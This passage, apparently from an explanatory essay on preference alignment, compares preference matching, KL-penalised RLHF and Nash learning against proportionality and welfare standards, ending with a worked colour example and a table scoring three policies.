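Applied directly, the method produced unreadable text. A 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model had a perplexity of 2,344, versus about 7 with ordinary RLHF (lower perplexity usually means more natural text). This happened because the formula gives every possible string some probability, and nearly all strings are nonsense. A string whose reward is 10 lower than a good answer's is about 1/22,000 as likely, but 22,000 such strings together are as likely as the good answer. Xiao and colleagues responded by applying the entropy term only to meaningful responses and heavily penalising the rest.

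Preference matching does not solve the problem of duplicates. If two answers are equally popular and one of them has two wordings, matching gives that answer two thirds of the probability. With a KL penalty and the same rewards, an answer's total probability does not depend on how the reference policy divides the answer's probability among its wordings. The reference policy therefore causes the bias that preference matching removes, but it also prevents the number of wordings from changing an answer's total probability in ordinary RLHF.

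The modified method reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's target from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the OPT model. This measures agreement with the reward model, which may not reflect how opinion is divided among people. In the second column of the 51–49 example, a matching policy would answer A 37% of the time, although 51% of people prefer it.

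Nash learning cannot match preferences either, because it always gives the Condorcet winner when there is one. Shi and colleagues prove that changing the payoff does not help. Even under Bradley–Terry, no smooth function of the pairwise preferences makes every target policy the unique solution of its own game if the function cannot depend on the number of possible responses. The theorem concerns games without a penalty. If Bradley–Terry holds and the payoff is the log-odds, adding the entropy term for both players splits the game into two separate maximisations, each with the matching policy as its solution.

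Proportionality could also mean giving each response as often as it is someone's favourite. Pairwise votes generally don't contain enough information to do this. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If the halves instead rank them B, A, C and C, A, B, the pairs still split evenly, but B is the favourite of half the population. Telling these populations apart requires full rankings or several votes from the same person.

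Proportional answers also please fewer users than always siding with the majority. If 90% of users prefer one answer and the model gives it 90% of the time without knowing who is asking, 82% of users get the answer they prefer. Always giving the majority's answer would raise that to 90%, but the minority would never get the answer it prefers.

### One population, several best methods

The colour example is small enough to score three policies against each standard. Without a penalty and with evenly sampled pairs, reward-based training and IPO both produce a policy that always answers red. The Nash policy always answers blue. A proportional policy answers blue 60% of the time and red 40%, matching people's first choices. Utilities run from 1 for a person's first choice to 0 for their last.

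| Standard | Always red | Always blue | Proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average utility, second choices worth 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Average utility, blue's supporters value red at 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Win rate against always blue | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Lowest chance that anyone gets their favourite | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Answer stays the same without green | no | yes | yes |

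Each policy ranks first by at least one standard. Average welfare alone can favour red or blue, depending on how much blue's supporters mind getting red. If people choose without noise, the populations in the first two rows vote identically, so a developer who cares about average welfare cannot tell from comparisons whether to train the red or the blue policy.
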